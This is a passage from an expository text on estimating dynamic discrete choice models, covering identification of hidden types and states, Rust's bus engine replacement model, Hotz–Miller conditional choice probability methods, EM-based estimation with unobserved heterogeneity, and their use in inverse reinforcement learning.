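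Earlier results for repeated yes-or-no choices, with no other recorded variables, needed 2M − 1 periods to find M types, so an observer would need nine years of records to find five types of bus. Kasahara and Shimotsu's main insight is that a recorded variable such as mileage can replace some of those years. Each possible sequence of mileages adds an equation that the same types have to satisfy. In the simplest case, three periods are therefore enough to find any number of types, provided that mileage takes at least that many values.

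This works only if the types respond differently to mileage. A higher replacement rate for one type is not enough. With three types, for instance, the condition fails if one type's replacement probability is midway between the other two's at every mileage.

The number of periods also depends on what else differs between types. The table gives cases from *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices* (Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2006), an earlier version of the work.

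| Situation | Periods that suffice |
|---|---|
| Types differ in their choices and in where they start, and any recorded state can follow any other | 3 |
| The same, but all types start out alike | 4 |
| Mileage can rise by only zero, one or two bins a period, as in Rust's garage (up to three types) | 4 |
| Types also differ in their transition probabilities, but another recorded variable evolves in the same way for all of them | 4 |
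| Types also differ in their transition probabilities, with no such variable, or last period's choice directly affects this one | 6 |

The last case needs six periods because each period's state and choice affect the next period's, so neighbouring periods don't provide separate evidence about the type. Kasahara and Shimotsu solve this problem by selecting histories in which the recorded state and choice are the same in periods one, three and five. For an agent of a given type, the outcomes in periods two, four and six are then independent of each other, so the observer has three separate pieces of evidence about the type, as in the lemons example.

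With these six periods, the observer can distinguish lasting differences between agents from a real effect of past choices. Rust faced this question when he found that, for the newer buses, last month's decision helped predict this month's.

These conditions are sufficient but not always necessary, so fewer periods may still be enough. But no method can recover more unknowns than the data have independent frequencies. With two mileages and two actions, three years of records supply 63 independent frequencies. If types can differ in everything and their probabilities can change from year to year, a model with two types has 55 unknowns and a model with three has 83, so no method could recover three types.

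All this assumes unlimited data. To estimate the types from a finite sample, researchers often use the EM algorithm, which alternates between guessing each agent's type and re-estimating the probabilities.

### When the record starts partway through

In the lemons example, the records began when the buses were new. Suppose instead that they begin after the garage has been running for decades. The manager replaces engines in lemons four times as often as in sound buses, so on the first day of the records, 80 per cent of the buses with a brand-new engine are lemons. Only about one in fifteen of the buses with a ten-year-old engine is a lemon.

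This is the initial conditions problem. An observer who assumes that half the buses at every engine age are lemons expects the manager to replace 25 per cent of the new engines in the first year, but he replaces 34 per cent. Aguirregabiria and Mira warn that dealing with the problem can make estimation much more complicated.

The observer can avoid this problem by using only buses whose records begin on the day of purchase. Every engine then starts at age zero, so its starting age gives no information about the bus. But this discards data, and there is no equivalent for people whose relevant history began in childhood.

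Another solution is to assume that each type has settled into its long-run pattern. The observer can calculate this pattern from the type's choice and transition probabilities, so the starting states add no new unknowns. In the old garage, this method would correctly find that 80 per cent of the buses with brand-new engines are lemons. It would give the wrong answer if the company had recently expanded its fleet or changed its routes.

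Kasahara and Shimotsu don't need that assumption. They let each type have its own unknown distribution of starting states and recover it along with the other unknowns. This adds unknowns, but differences in where the types start also help tell them apart, so the simplest case in the table requires three periods when the types start differently and four when they don't.

### A hidden state that changes

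Unlike a permanent type, a hidden state can change between observations. For example, a patent owner decides every year whether to pay to renew the patent. He knows how profitable it is that year, but the observer sees only whether he renews. For a bus engine, the hidden state might be the condition of the roads.

*Nonparametric identification of dynamic models with unobserved state variables* (Hu and Shum, 2012) shows that five consecutive periods of records can determine how the recorded and hidden variables evolve together. Four periods are enough if the probabilities governing this evolution stay the same over time. The observer then knows the transition probabilities and the agent's choice probabilities in every combination of recorded and hidden state.

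They make two main assumptions about timing. First, what happens next depends only on the current recorded and hidden states and the current choice. Second, last month's hidden state can affect this month's records only through this month's hidden state or last month's records. For example, bad roads last month can matter for this month's mileage only if they are still bad, affected last month's mileage, or led the manager to replace the engine.

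The proof extends the matrix calculation used for the lemons, and it is easiest to follow when the hidden state has a few levels. Let w be this month's record, meaning the mileage and the decision, and let x be this month's hidden state. Let v be next month's record, u last month's and z the one before that. Under the assumptions,

f(v, w | u, z) = Σₓ f(v | w, x) f(w | u, x) f(x | u, z).

The observer can measure only the left-hand side. But the first factor on the right doesn't depend on u, and the third doesn't depend on w. For any fixed w and u, the observer can arrange the left-hand side as a matrix, with a row for each value of v and a column for each value of z. (If the records take more values than the hidden state, the observer groups them so that the matrix is square.)

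The observer then builds four of these matrices, from two values of w and two of u. Multiplying one matrix by the inverse of another with the same u cancels the third factor. Doing this for both values of u and combining the results leaves a single matrix. Its eigenvectors give f(v | w₁, x), the distribution of next month's record at each level of the hidden state, and its eigenvalues are

f(w₁ | u₁, x) f(w₂ | u₂, x) / [ f(w₂ | u₁, x) f(w₁ | u₂, x) ].

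Once the observer knows f(v | w, x), they can recover the distribution of this month's hidden state. This requires four months of records. With a fifth month, the observer can repeat the calculation for last month's hidden state and learn how the hidden state changes. If the probabilities don't change over time, the observer can reuse f(v | w, x) for last month, and four months are enough. Except in the first few periods, the calculation also gives the distribution of the hidden state alongside each recorded state, which a researcher can use as a starting point for simulating the agent's future.

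The method requires the matrices to be invertible, so the records must vary with the hidden state and take at least as many values as it does. If the hidden state is continuous, at least one recorded variable must be continuous too. The eigenvalues must also differ between levels of the hidden state.

These conditions can easily fail. An earlier version of the paper, *Nonparametric Identification of Dynamic Models with Unobserved State Variables* (Hu and Shum, 2008), tests them on two variants of Rust's bus engine replacement model. The conditions hold when the hidden state changes how fast a bus accumulates mileage, but fail when it changes only the manager's payoff from keeping the engine.

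The formula for the eigenvalues shows one reason. Each f(w | u, x) is the probability of this month's mileage times the probability of this month's decision. The decision depends only on the current mileage and hidden state, so its probability appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, and cancels. If the mileage doesn't depend on the hidden state, every level of the hidden state has the same eigenvalue and the observer can't tell the levels apart.

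So this proof doesn't cover a hidden variable that changes over time and affects only the reward, such as a manager's mood, though an observer studying preferences might most want to find that kind. Kasahara and Shimotsu's simplest case can cover such a variable if it never changes. Hu and Shum also point out that a model with specific formulas for costs and wear may be identified even where their conditions fail, but the observer's conclusions then depend on the formulas being right.

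### What remains undetermined

Even when these methods succeed, the observer still has to label the types. The bus calculation gives 0.1 and 0.4, and the observer has to decide that 0.4 corresponds to a lemon. Kasahara and Shimotsu suggest ordering types by their share of the population, but the shares are equal here, so the observer would have to order them by replacement rate instead.

When the hidden state changes over time, its levels must also be labeled consistently across recorded states. The observer finds the levels separately for each recorded state, and needs to know which level at low mileage corresponds to which level at high mileage. Hu and Shum assume that some known feature of next month's record, such as its median mileage, always rises with the hidden state. This fixes the order of the levels, but their scale is arbitrary, so the observer can tell that the roads were worse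 in May than in April but not how much worse.

The number of types is often uncertain too. Three years of records on the lemons fit two types perfectly, but they also perfectly fit three types with replacement probabilities of 0.05, 0.25 and 0.45, making up about 28, 44 and 28 per cent of the fleet. A fourth year of records would in principle distinguish two types from three. But the manager would replace the engine four years running in 1.29 per cent of buses if there were two types and 1.32 per cent if there were three. Even using the full four-year records, the observer would need tens of thousands of buses to tell which was right. Kasahara and Shimotsu take the number of types as known in estimation.

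Finally, an observer who knows each type's choice probabilities must still solve the previous section's problem separately for each type. Hu and Shum do this by setting one action's reward to zero in every combination of recorded and hidden state and assuming the discount factor is known. The zero-reward assumption is stronger than an ordinary anchor because it must also hold across the hidden states.

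In the lemons example, age makes no difference to the manager, so keeping and replacing an engine lead to equally good futures. The log odds of keeping therefore equal the reward for keeping minus the reward for replacing, which is 2.20 for a sound bus and 0.41 for a lemon. The difference of 1.79 could mean that a lemon costs that much more a year to run than a sound bus, or that its engine costs that much less to replace, and the manager's choices would be the same either way. Both figures are in units of the choice shocks, so if the shocks are larger for lemons, the figures are on different scales and the observer can't subtract one from the other.

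## How can choice frequencies replace solving the agent's decision problem?

Even when only one reward fits the data, the observer still has to find it. The obvious method is slow when there are many states, because the observer has to solve the agent's whole decision problem for each guess at the reward, compare the resulting behaviour with the records and adjust the guess. In the early 1990s, two economists found a way to get most of that solution from the agent's recorded choices. Their method is easiest to explain when the choice shocks are again the only thing missing from the records.

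### Solving the problem for every guess

Rust estimated Zurcher's costs with what he called the *nested fixed-point algorithm*, which has two loops. The outer loop tries values for the cost parameters. For each set of values, the inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation to get Q, and the softmax rule turns Q into a probability of replacement at each mileage. The computer uses these probabilities to calculate the *likelihood*, the probability that the model assigns to all the recorded decisions together. The outer loop then adjusts the parameters to raise the likelihood and stops when no small change raises it further.

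The *fixed point* is the Q that stays the same when put into the right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation. Applying the equation repeatedly converges to it. But with Rust's monthly discount factor of 0.9999, each pass is only guaranteed to remove a ten-thousandth of the error, so cutting the error to a tenth could take about 23,000 passes. Rust therefore relied on Newton's method, which needs only a few steps. Each step solves a system of linear equations with one equation per state.

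With 90 mileage bins, each guess took Rust four minutes, one to solve the fixed point and three to compute the likelihood and its derivatives from 16,000 monthly observations. The work in a Newton step grows with the cube of the number of states, so with 900 bins the fixed point alone would have taken nearly 17 hours per guess, unless the program exploited special structure.

Economists have also tried to speed up the search without using choice frequencies. Su and Judd (2012) treated Q as an unknown alongside the costs, and required the Bellman equation to hold only at the end of the search. They reported large speedups, but according to Rawat and Rust this was because they compared their method with a version of Rust's that used the slow repeated passes. When Rust's method uses Newton's method in the inner loop, the two take roughly the same time. Rawat and Rust also cite a 2026 method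 by Oğuz and Bray that avoids the inner loop by rewriting the Bellman equation, and is reported to be up to a thousand times faster.

### Reading future values from choices

Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, avoided the inner loop by using the agent's choices as evidence about the value it expects in the future. This works because the agent has already solved its decision problem, and how often it takes each action depends on the solution.

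With Gumbel shocks, V(s) is the logarithm of the denominator in the softmax rule, so for any action a the rule gives

V(s) = Q(s,a) − log π(a|s).

The term −log π(a|s) is the value to the agent of being free to choose instead of being committed to a. This value is almost zero if the agent nearly always takes a, and 3.00 units of the choice shocks if it takes a only 5 per cent of the time.

Hotz and Miller proved more generally that, for a wide range of shock distributions, the choice probabilities in a state determine the differences in value between the actions. The Gumbel distribution is convenient because the conversion is just a logarithm. Ransom points out in *Estimating Dynamic Models Without Solving Value Functions* that there is no such formula for V when the shocks are normally distributed, so the observer has to simulate V.

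The formula still contains Q(s,a), which includes the value of later states, so it saves the most work when one action's value is easy to calculate. Hotz and Miller chose such a case, the contraceptive decisions of married couples in a 1975 American survey. In each period a couple could use no contraception, a temporary method such as the pill, or sterilisation, which the model treats as irreversible. The couple's payoff depended on the number and ages of their children, so the state had to include the dates of all births. With at most one birth a year, twenty years of marriage can produce about a million birth histories.

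After sterilisation, a couple has no more contraceptive decisions to make, so the value of sterilisation depends only on the children they already have. The value of waiting is this period's payoff plus the discounted value of entering the next period with the choice still open. By the formula, the value of that open choice is the value of being sterilised next period minus the log of the probability that couples in that position choose sterilisation. The observer averages this over whether a child arrives in the meantime, and the calculation involves no decisions beyond the next period.

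Hotz and Miller thought reducing computation was important because the amount of computation required had kept researchers from trying alternative versions of their models. Yet estimates in job-search research had turned out to be very sensitive to the version used.

### Replacing a bus engine

Replacing an engine doesn't end the manager's problem, but it resets the mileage, which is nearly as useful. Let p(x) be the probability that he replaces an engine at mileage x, let x⁺ be next month's mileage if he keeps it, and let 0 be next month's mileage if he replaces it. Using replacement as the action a in the formula gives

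Q(keep, x) = r(keep, x) + β[Q(replace, x⁺) − log p(x⁺)]

Q(replace, x) = r(replace) + β[Q(replace, 0) − log p(0)].

If a replacement costs the same at every mileage, Q(replace, x⁺) and Q(replace, 0) are equal, so they cancel when we subtract the second line from the first. The difference on the left is the log odds of keeping the engine, so

r(keep, x) − r(replace) = log[(1 − p(x))/p(x)] + β log[p(x⁺)/p(0)].

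Every quantity on the right-hand side of the equation except β is a choice frequency. Suppose β is 0.9 and the manager replaces 20 per cent of engines at the current mileage, 25 per cent at the next mileage and 2 per cent just after a replacement. The first term is log(0.80/0.20), or 1.39, and the second is 0.9 × log(0.25/0.02), or 2.27. This month's advantage of keeping the engine over replacing it is therefore 1.39 + 2.27 = 3.66 units.

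A manager who keeps the engine gives up a fresh one, which would be worth 2.53 units more next month than the old one. He still keeps the engine 80 per cent of the time, so the immediate saving from keeping it must be larger than the 1.39 that an observer would infer by ignoring the future. If next month's mileage is uncertain, the observer averages log p(x⁺) over the possible mileages, weighted by their probabilities.

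### Problems without a reset

The future values cancelled because replacing the engine next month would leave the manager in the same position whatever he did this month. In many problems no single action does this, but a sequence of actions can. Economists say a problem has *finite dependence* if any two first choices can be followed by sequences of actions that lead to the same distribution of states within a fixed number of periods. The observer uses these sequences only to work out which choice probabilities the calculation needs, so the agent doesn't have to follow them in practice.

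Consider a woman who decides each year whether to work or stay at home, and whose state is her years of work experience. If she works this year and stays at home next year, she ends up with one more year of experience. If she does the two in the opposite order, she ends up in the same place. Suppose a year at home has a reward of zero, and let r be the reward of a year's work at her present experience. Applying the formula once along each path gives

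log odds of working now = (1 − β)r + β log[π(work now)/π(home with one more year)].

Suppose she works with probability 0.6 at her present experience and would work with probability 0.7 with one more year. With β = 0.9, the equation becomes 0.41 = 0.1r + 0.62, so r is −2.18. In this model, she dislikes working and does it for the experience, whereas an observer who ignored the future would conclude that she slightly prefers working to staying at home.

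According to Ransom, the future values cancel after at most three periods in models with finite dependence, though the number depends on the model. If they never cancel, the observer has to add up the agent's expected payoffs over the whole future. *A simulation estimator for dynamic models of discrete choice* (Hotz, Miller and colleagues, 1994) extended the method to problems without a terminating action by simulating futures.

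### Estimating a reward with a few parameters

The bus formula gives a separate running cost for each mileage. Researchers more often assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(s,a) = Σₖ θₖ fₖ(s,a), and estimate the weights θ. The *two-step CCP estimator* does this without requiring finite dependence.

In the first step, the observer estimates the choice and transition probabilities from the records. In the second, they calculate how much of each feature the agent can expect in total if it takes action a now and then behaves as the records show. This discounted total, Rₖ(s,a), satisfies

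Rₖ(s,a) = fₖ(s,a) + β E[ Σₐ′ π(a′|s′) Rₖ(s′,a′) ].

This resembles the Bellman equation but has no maximum or log-sum in it, since the behaviour is already known. It is a set of linear equations that doesn't involve θ, so the observer solves it once. One more set of linear equations gives E(s,a), the discounted total of the future shocks that come with the agent's chosen actions. The average shock that comes with a chosen action is −log π(a|s), so this too depends only on the frequencies. Then

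Q(s,a) = Σₖ θₖ Rₖ(s,a) + E(s,a),

and the observer finds the θ that makes the recorded choices most likely under the softmax rule. This last part is an ordinary logit regression with a correction term, which any statistics package can run. With K features, Rawat and Rust count K + 1 sets of linear equations for the whole estimation. The nested fixed-point algorithm has to solve several for every guess.

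The miniature garage shows how this works. The manager there replaces 5 per cent of low-mileage engines and 50 per cent of high-mileage ones, and β is 0.9. Let c be the yearly cost of running a high-mileage engine and K the cost of a replacement, and suppose that low-mileage engines cost nothing to run. If the manager keeps a high-mileage engine this year and then behaves as usual, he can expect 1.59 more discounted years of high-mileage running than if he had replaced it, and 0.47 fewer discounted replacements. The future shocks are worth 0.58 more to him, because he is more likely to face close decisions, where shocks matter most. The same calculation for a low-mileage engine gives a second equation:

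High mileage: 0 = −1.589c + 0.470K + 0.583

Low mileage: 2.944 = −0.147c + 0.867K + 0.146.

The left-hand sides are the log odds of keeping the engine. The solution is c = 1.39 and K = 3.46, the same running-cost reward as before, and the observer never had to solve the manager's problem. Rust's model would give up to 90 such equations with two unknown costs, so no pair of costs would satisfy them all, and the regression would find the pair that fits best.

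Choice frequencies can replace solving the agent's problem in estimation, but usually not in counterfactual predictions. If routes get longer or the law changes, the observer has no choice frequencies for the new conditions and has to solve the agent's problem, though only once for each prediction. Hotz and Miller mention an exception, where another group in the data already behaves as the group being studied would after the change.

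### Rarely visited states

The method's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the estimated choice frequencies. The bus formula uses the logarithm of p(0), the probability that the manager, Zurcher, replaces a newly installed engine. Zurcher replaced 60 engines in the 104 buses that Rust used for his estimates, and the lowest mileage at replacement was 121,300. The observed replacement frequency for a new engine is therefore zero, and its logarithm is minus infinity.

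Estimates can be inaccurate even for a state in which the agent sometimes replaces the engine. Suppose the true probability of replacing the engine again just after a replacement is 2 per cent, as in the earlier example, and the observer has records of 100 such decisions. There is a 13 per cent chance that the records show no replacements. If they show one, the estimated advantage of keeping the older engine is 4.28 instead of 3.66, and if they show four it is 3.04. In the work example, dividing by 1 − β magnifies errors tenfold. If the woman's estimated chance of staying at home with one more year of experience were 0.32 instead of 0.30, the estimated reward of working would be −1.60 instead of −2.18.

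The nested fixed-point algorithm is less vulnerable to this problem because, unlike raw frequencies, it uses the cost formula to link the states. If running costs rise linearly, Zurcher's decisions at 200,000 miles are also evidence about what he would do at 5,000.

Hotz and Miller smoothed the frequencies to fill the empty cells. For each birth history, they averaged the choices of couples with similar histories, giving more weight to the most similar. This introduces a bias, because similar couples are not identical. They showed that a suitable combination of several smoothed estimates removes the bias in large samples.

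Smoothing can't make up for situations that are missing from the data. An observer with records only of young couples has no choice frequencies for the later decisions those couples are anticipating. The nested fixed-point algorithm could still produce an estimate by calculating those decisions from the assumed payoffs, but its reliability would depend on assumptions about later life, for which the observer has no records.

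Hotz and Miller had only one survey, so they had to use older couples' choices to predict what younger couples would do later. This works if the conditions of family life stay the same, and they acknowledge that this requirement rules out questions about business cycles or long-term social change. They also assumed that the records include everything that influenced couples' choices except the choice shocks. If a hidden variable also influenced those choices, the observer would need choice probabilities that depend on it too.

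### Improving the frequencies by iteration

In 2002, Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira proposed a method called *nested pseudo-likelihood* to reduce the noise. As Rawat and Rust describe it, the observer starts with the two-step estimate and computes the choice probabilities that the estimated reward implies. The observer then estimates the reward again, using these probabilities instead of the raw frequencies. If repeating these steps eventually stops changing the estimate, it equals the one from the nested fixed-point algorithm fitted to the same choices. This in effect swaps the two loops, so the computer updates the agent's policy only once for each new estimate of the reward.

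The procedure works because small errors in a policy that is close to the best one have little effect on its value. In the miniature garage, suppose the observer has the right costs, but the records happen to show the manager replacing 40 per cent of high-mileage engines instead of 50. The short formula gives the difference in value between low and high mileage as log(0.40/0.05), or 2.08, but the true figure is 2.30. If the observer instead adds up the costs and shocks that the manager would expect under the 40 per cent policy, the difference is 2.33. Putting 2.33 into the softmax rule gives a replacement rate of 50.7 per cent, so one round removes more than nine-tenths of the error.

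In practice the observer has to estimate the costs from the same noisy records, so the gain from iteration depends on how much the reward formula restricts the replacement rates. With two unknown costs and only two mileages, iteration would change nothing, because for any two replacement rates there is a pair of costs that fits them. In Rust's model, two costs must fit 90 rates, so iteration can help much more.

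Aguirregabiria and Mira showed that in large samples, noise in the initial frequencies doesn't affect the precision of their estimates. In small samples it can, which is why they iterate. The iterations converge only if the first estimate of the policy is close enough to the true one.

### The method in inverse reinforcement learning

Maximum-entropy IRL, as Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced it in 2008, also solves the agent's problem again at every update of the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities* (Sharma, Kitani and Groeger, 2017) replaces these repeated solutions with Hotz and Miller's formula. The method starts by computing a single matrix of how often the expert is expected to visit each state from each other state, with later visits discounted. It then needs only matrix multiplication to compute the values for each new guess at the reward.

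They compared the two methods on simulated grids, where an agent moves in four directions towards a target and avoids obstacles. A random wind sometimes blows the agent to a neighbouring cell. On a 32 × 32 grid, 50 updates took 584 seconds with maximum-entropy IRL and 271 seconds with the new method. On a 128 × 128 grid, which has 16,384 states, the same number of updates took 15,062 and 3,119 seconds. The advantage also grew with the discount factor, because a more patient agent's problem takes longer to solve, while the time needed to compute the matrix stays about the same. When the reward was a neural network, the new method was four to six times as fast.

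However, the new method needed more demonstrations than maximum-entropy IRL. In a harder grid, where only a few blocks of cells carried a reward, both methods did poorly with fewer than 20 demonstrations and matched the expert with more than 60. Between those numbers, maximum-entropy IRL did better. With the neural-network reward, it needed about 20 demonstrations to match the expert, while the new method needed about 40.

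In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021) showed that the methods in this family all choose the reward that makes the expert's actions most likely, and differ only in the policy they use to value future rewards. The nested fixed-point algorithm and maximum causal entropy IRL, a later version of Ziebart's method, both use the best policy for the current estimate of the reward. These two are the same estimator when the reward is a weighted sum of features. The two-step method uses the expert's observed policy, and nested pseudo-likelihood starts from that policy and updates it.

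The table shows average training times in seconds. MountainCar is a standard test in which a car must build momentum to climb a hill. Objectworld is a grid of coloured objects where the reward depends on the distance to certain colours.

| Problem | States | Maximum causal entropy IRL | Nested pseudo-likelihood | Two-step CCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 10,000 | 4,196 | 589 | 194 |
| Objectworld, 16 × 16, four colours | 256 | 32 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
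| Objectworld, 32 × 32, four colours | 1,024 | 472 | 30 | 11 |
| Objectworld, 64 × 64, four colours | 4,096 | 10,699 | 341 | 104 |

With plenty of demonstrations, all three methods recovered similar rewards, so the fastest was the best choice. With few demonstrations, the result depended on the features. In one test, three features described every cell of a grid: whether it was on a path, contained an obstacle or was the goal. A few demonstrations are enough to show that the expert avoids obstacles, and maximum causal entropy IRL could apply this to cells the expert had never visited. The two-step method did poorly because it needed reliable choice frequencies for every cell. Nested pseudo-likelihood also did poorly, which suggests that iteration can't correct a very poor first estimate.

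In MountainCar, each state had its own feature, so the expert's behavior in one state gave no information about the others, and all the methods needed about 400 demonstrations. In Objectworld, the methods also performed equally, doing badly with few demonstrations and well with many. But Sharma and colleagues had found a clear disadvantage for the two-step method in the same kind of world, so it remains uncertain how much extra data the method needs with a neural-network reward.

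The methods in both studies are now of historical interest because they store numbers for every pair of states, and even the 128 × 128 grid has 268 million such pairs. Later researchers kept Hotz and Miller's idea but used temporal-difference learning, which learns the expected future totals from sampled transitions.

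## How is the reward estimated when a state variable is hidden?

The two-step method starts by counting how often the agent takes each action in each state, which the observer can't do if part of the state is hidden. In the fleet where half the buses are lemons, the manager replaces 40 per cent of engines a year in lemons and 10 per cent in sound buses, but the records don't show which buses are lemons. The observer needs to know that to count replacements among lemons, and the only evidence is how often the manager replaced each bus's engine.

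According to Arcidiacono and Miller (2007), *CCP Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity*, many economists avoided choice-frequency methods because they believed the methods couldn't handle hidden variables. Arcidiacono and Miller got around the circularity with the EM algorithm. The final version of the paper is Arcidiacono and Miller (2011), *Conditional Choice Probability Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models With Unobserved Heterogeneity*.

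### Estimating types and rewards together

The observer chooses the number of types and guesses each type's share of the population, choice probabilities and reward. The algorithm then improves these guesses in rounds.

Each round begins by computing the probability that each agent belongs to each type. Suppose the manager keeps an engine for two years and replaces it in the third. This history has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 if the bus is sound and 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144 if it is a lemon. If the two types are equally common, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.081/(0.081 + 0.144) = 0.36 that the bus is sound and 0.64 that it is a lemon. Averaging these probabilities over all the buses gives the new share of each type.

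The observer can now count replacements by type, treating this bus as 0.36 of a sound bus and 0.64 of a lemon. In an example with 2,000 new buses and three years of records, the manager replaces 225 of the original engines in the third year and keeps 945. The 225 buses count as 225 × 0.64 = 144 lemons. A bus that still has its original engine after three years has a 0.23 chance of being a lemon, so the other 945 count as 216 lemons. The third-year replacement rate for lemons is therefore 144/(144 + 216), or 40 per cent. The same calculation gives 10 per cent for sound buses, compared with a pooled rate of 19 per cent.

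In the last step, the observer re-estimates the reward by running the logit regression from the two-step method, but with every decision entered once for each type and weighted by the probability that the agent belongs to that type. The future values come from the new type-specific choice probabilities. The next round uses the new reward to recalculate how likely each history is under each type, and the rounds continue until the estimates stop changing. Arcidiacono and Miller re-estimate the reward before updating the choice probabilities, but note that other orders lead to the same final estimates.

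In the lemons example, the weighted replacement rates are the same at every engine age, so old engines no longer seem cheaper to run than new ones.

That calculation started from the correct probabilities, 10 and 40 per cent. Suppose the observer instead guesses that the manager replaces 20 per cent of engines in one half of the fleet and 30 per cent in the other. With three years of records on a large fleet, one round changes these figures to 19 and 31 per cent, and further rounds bring them to 10 and 40 per cent.

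If the observer assigned each bus wholly to its more likely type instead of using fractional counts, every bus with at least one replacement in three years would count as a lemon. The estimated replacement rates would then be 47 per cent for lemons and zero for sound buses. Arcidiacono and Miller's method is designed to estimate how common each type is, and it may leave considerable doubt about any particular agent's type.

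The algorithm also makes the reward easier to compute. The likelihood of a bus's history is a sum over the types, so its logarithm doesn't split into a separate term for each decision. The weighted regression holds the type probabilities fixed within each round, so it does have a separate term for each decision.

### Two ways to update the choice probabilities

Counting weighted choices is one way to update the type-specific choice probabilities. The other is to calculate them from the latest reward estimate with the softmax rule, as nested pseudo-likelihood does when there are no hidden types.

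The trade-off is the same as without hidden types, except that dividing the data among types makes the counts even noisier in rarely visited states. The softmax rule reduces the noise, but an error in the reward formula then also affects the choice probabilities.

In practice, the observer can smooth the counts. Arcidiacono and Miller's *Supplement to “Conditional Choice Probability Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models”* (2011) does this in a simulated bus problem, using a logit regression to predict replacement from time, mileage, the hidden type and a recorded characteristic of the bus. The computer re-estimates the regression's 36 coefficients in every round.

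The same simulation also covers records that start after a bus has been running for some time. Every bus begins with zero mileage and runs for 30 periods, but the estimation uses only the last 20. A bus's first recorded mileage is therefore already evidence about its type, so Arcidiacono and Miller let the starting probability of each type depend on that mileage and the bus's recorded characteristic. They update this relationship along with the other estimates.

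### When the hidden state changes

The algorithm also works for a hidden state that moves between levels over time. The observer then needs the probability of each level in each period and the probability of moving between levels.

Suppose the buses are identical but the roads are either good or bad, and the records don't include road conditions. The manager replaces 10 per cent of engines a year on good roads and 40 per cent on bad ones. The roads have an 80 per cent chance of staying the same from one year to the next, and are equally likely to be good or bad at the start. As before, the manager keeps the engine twice and then replaces it.

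The observer works forward through the years. The probability that the roads are good in the first year and the manager keeps the engine is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. For bad roads it is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The roads may then change before the second decision, so the figures for the first two years together are

good: (0.45 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 0.2) × 0.9 = 0.378

bad: (0.45 × 0.2 + 0.30 × 0.8) × 0.6 = 0.198.

Repeating the step for the third year, when the manager replaces the engine, gives 0.034 and 0.094. The probability that the roads were bad in the third year is therefore 0.094/(0.034 + 0.094), or 73 per cent. A similar calculation that works backward from the last year gives 45 per cent for the first year and 53 per cent for the second.

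With two levels, each step takes a few multiplications, so ten years of monthly records take only 120 steps. To update the chance that good roads turn bad, the observer divides the expected number of such changes by the expected number of times they could have happened. Arcidiacono and Miller took this approach from James Hamilton's work in macroeconomics, which uses the EM algorithm to study economies that switch between regimes.

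A permanent type is the special case in which the chance of changing level is zero. In the 2007 version, the chance of a change doesn't depend on what the agent does. This assumption suits road conditions but not engine wear, because the wear disappears when the manager replaces the engine.

### Choice probabilities first, reward afterwards

Arcidiacono and Miller also describe a variant that infers the hidden variable before estimating any reward. The observer runs the EM algorithm with weighted choice frequencies in place of the choice probabilities that the reward implies. When the algorithm converges, the observer has choice probabilities for each type and can estimate the reward with any of the previous section's estimators. These include the simulation method of Hotz, Miller and colleagues, so the variant doesn't require finite dependence.

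This method requires a recorded outcome that depends on the hidden variable, such as a wage or a price. For the buses, this might be fuel use, if lemons burn more fuel.

Estimating the types before the reward lets the observer try several reward formulas without repeating the search for types. It also prevents a wrong formula from distorting the type estimates.

### Tests on simulated agents

Arcidiacono and Miller tested these methods by simulating agents with known rewards and trying to recover those rewards. One simulation in the 2007 paper has 5,000 teenagers, each with up to five periods of records. In each period they drop out, stay in school and use drugs, or stay in school without using drugs. Some enjoy drugs and others hate them. Teenagers learn their own preference only by trying drugs, and the observer never sees it directly. Those who have used drugs also get a lower reward if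 they stop, because of withdrawal.

Arcidiacono and Miller repeated this simulation 500 times and compared their algorithm with full solution of the teenagers' problem. The true share of teenagers who would enjoy drugs was 0.70, and all the methods recovered it with a standard error of 0.014. The true utility of drugs to those teenagers was 2. Full solution gave an average estimate of 2.00, with a standard error of 0.074. The new algorithm gave 1.99 (standard error 0.087) when it updated choice probabilities from the reward, and 2.00 (standard error 0.099) when it used weighted counts. It was therefore less precise than full solution but almost unbiased. However, the types in this test are very different. Teenagers who dislike drugs get a utility of −15 from them, so hardly any would use them again after trying them once.

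The other simulation has five periods of records from 3,000 markets, each with up to two firms. Firms decide whether to enter, stay or leave. They know whether demand is high or low, but the observer sees only prices and the firms' decisions. The table shows the estimates averaged over 100 simulations.

| Quantity | True value | Ignoring hidden demand | Estimating everything together | Choice probabilities first |
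|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of one firm on price | −0.30 | −0.18 | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| Effect of two firms on price | −0.70 | −0.41 | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| Chance that low demand stays low | 0.80 | | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Chance that high demand stays high | 0.70 | | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Profit from high demand | 0.50 | | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Effect of a competitor on profit | −1.00 | | −1.01 | −0.99 |
| Effect of entry costs on profit | −1.50 | | −1.50 | −1.51 |

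An observer who ignores demand underestimates the effect of competition on prices by about 40 per cent. More firms enter when demand is high, but high demand also raises prices, which hides part of the price reduction caused by competition. This comparison shows bias in the price equation, not in the reward.

These simulations show that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold, because the data came from the same model that the observer fitted. The observer also knew how many types or demand levels there were.

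According to the 2011 paper, the algorithm performed well in computing time and precision. It saves time because it avoids full solution, which requires solving the agent's problem for every type at each guess at the reward. With a changing hidden state that has five levels, Rust's 90 mileage bins become 450 states, and each step of Newton's method could take up to 125 times as much work. The new algorithm repeats a weighted regression instead, though it may need many rounds.

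### Clustering demonstrations by intention

In *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (2011), Monica Babeş-Vroman and colleagues use a similar method for demonstrations with different goals. They assume that each demonstration comes from someone pursuing one of several rewards. For example, one driver might care most about speed and another about safety. The EM algorithm alternates between calculating the probability that each demonstration reflects each reward and re-estimating each reward from the demonstrations, weighted by those probabilities.

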